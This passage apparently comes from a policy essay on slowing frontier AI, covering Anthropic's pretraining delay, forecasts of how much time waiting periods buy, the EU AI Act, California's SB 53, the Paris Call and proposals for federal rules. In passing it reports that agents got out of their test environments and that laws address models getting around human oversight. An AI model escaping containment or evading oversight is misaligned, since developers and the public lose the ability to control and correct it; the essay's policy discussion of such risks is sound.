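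He still rejects a complete stop, because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made a similar case with numbers, arguing that if things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology quickly and 60% when somebody else does, Anthropic would lower the chance by stopping alone. The figures are only guesses, and the leaders of every company can believe that theirs is the 80% company, in which case none of them stops.

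Another commenter asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Better evidence could come from the outside evaluators whom Anthropic has given employee-like access, if Anthropic lets them report on the delay.

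Anthropic's measures diverted more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Over six weeks, that comes to at least 600 person-weeks of work, or more than eleven person-years. Still, the company's shares rose on the news, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a leading company can announce a delay without alarming its investors.

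### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the main reason is that staff keep looking for better methods with the models they already have, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

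Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the wait recurs with every generation. The table combines Lifland's estimates with those from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same project's model to study superintelligence. All the estimates assume that companies wait every time.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
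|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delays stay fairly short because researchers keep using the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimate, even the 60-day wait would add only about a third of a year, though he warns that the ranges behind his figures are wide.

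Other critics were harsher. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei's proposal as an offer to slow down to about 50. After reading the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop the car. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

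The figure of two to three days, however, measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared people are for them. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to repair its monitoring, it will have better safeguards in place for its next model, even if that model arrives only three days late. This benefit doesn't extend to other companies' models, which the delay doesn't affect.

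### Laws that reach autonomy and internal use

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to respond to AI. The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, but the European Commission didn't gain its main powers over general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate those models, restrict their sale, and fine their providers up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

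Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over the agents that had got out of their test environments. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't apply to such tests because of an exemption for research.

The Act's text can support either side on whether it applies before a model goes on the market. It exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not "testing in real world conditions". A company could answer that it meant to test its agents in isolation and that they reached the real world by accident. But the Act also obliges developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks from the models' "development" as well as from their sale and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if the Act applied only once a model was on sale.

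The Act is similarly unclear about internal use. According to its preamble, the duties for models shouldn't apply to a model used only for a company's internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that an agent that writes most of a company's product code is fairly essential to the product, and that one that copies strangers' data affects their rights. If it loses these arguments, the Act will mostly apply to agents only after their developers' staff have used them for months.

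The Act's most direct rule about autonomy covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and must account for "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Many businesses will have given their agents a good deal of autonomy by then.

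California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. If the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between summaries.

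The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, so a report filed on time can still describe an incident that happened six months earlier.

SB 53 requires developers to keep the promises they publish but lets them choose what to promise, so a cautious company binds itself to more than a careless one does. If a company's published promises include a clause that lets it relax its safeguards when rivals do, it can use that clause without breaking them. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes.

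International agreements are looser still. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amodei also mentions a White House accord that recommended placing outside evaluators in AI companies, and a hotline on which the United States and China can report incidents to each other. The hotline could help each country learn from the other's failures, but it doesn't slow AI development in either.

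### Which rules bind every rival

A rule relieves a company of competitive pressure only if its rivals must obey it too. Utah's licensing law does this for prescriptions, because nobody may legally prescribe in the state without a licence or an agreement. The EU's AI Act does it in part, because it covers American, Chinese and European developers who sell in Europe, so none of them gains an advantage there by ignoring it. But they could still compete by giving unreleased models more autonomy if its exemptions turn out to be broad.

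SB 53 covers all large developers but applies a different standard to each. The Paris Call does not cover Google, which competes directly with two of its signatories. The company frameworks and Anthropic's November measures bind only the companies that wrote them, and the frameworks let those companies relax their limits when another company does.

Governments can also treat companies unequally by acting against one at a time. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, describes how the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. By that account, the government can halt a release quickly. But a company that expects to be halted alone has a reason to rush its release before officials act. A rule announced in advance for every company wouldn't give it that reason.

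Many people in the industry say they want such a rule. *Pacing the Frontier* has grown from 1,171 signatures to 1,386. Karpf noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but doubts that the industry should police itself at all. A company can agree that everyone should slow down without having to slow down itself until a law requires it.

Amodei's November proposals would put several of the voluntary measures into federal law. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they would have to admit outside evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The wait would add an observation period to the step that outsiders currently see least, and no American competitor could skip it. Lifland supports these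 ideas but wants a longer wait.

They disagree about how to slow the field beyond that. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models that reach dangerous capabilities without better safeguards, because companies would then profit from making AI safer. Johnson reports that he would let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He accepts that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but thinks their judgements about which models are dangerous will be contested while the science of risk assessment is so weak. A cap is cruder, since it slows careful and careless companies alike. But everyone would know the limit in advance, and a company couldn't escape it by writing a more persuasive safety report.

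Neither rule would bind China. Amodei appears to think the United States can make the risks very small mostly through its own laws, while limiting China's access to advanced chips. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as America could without losing.
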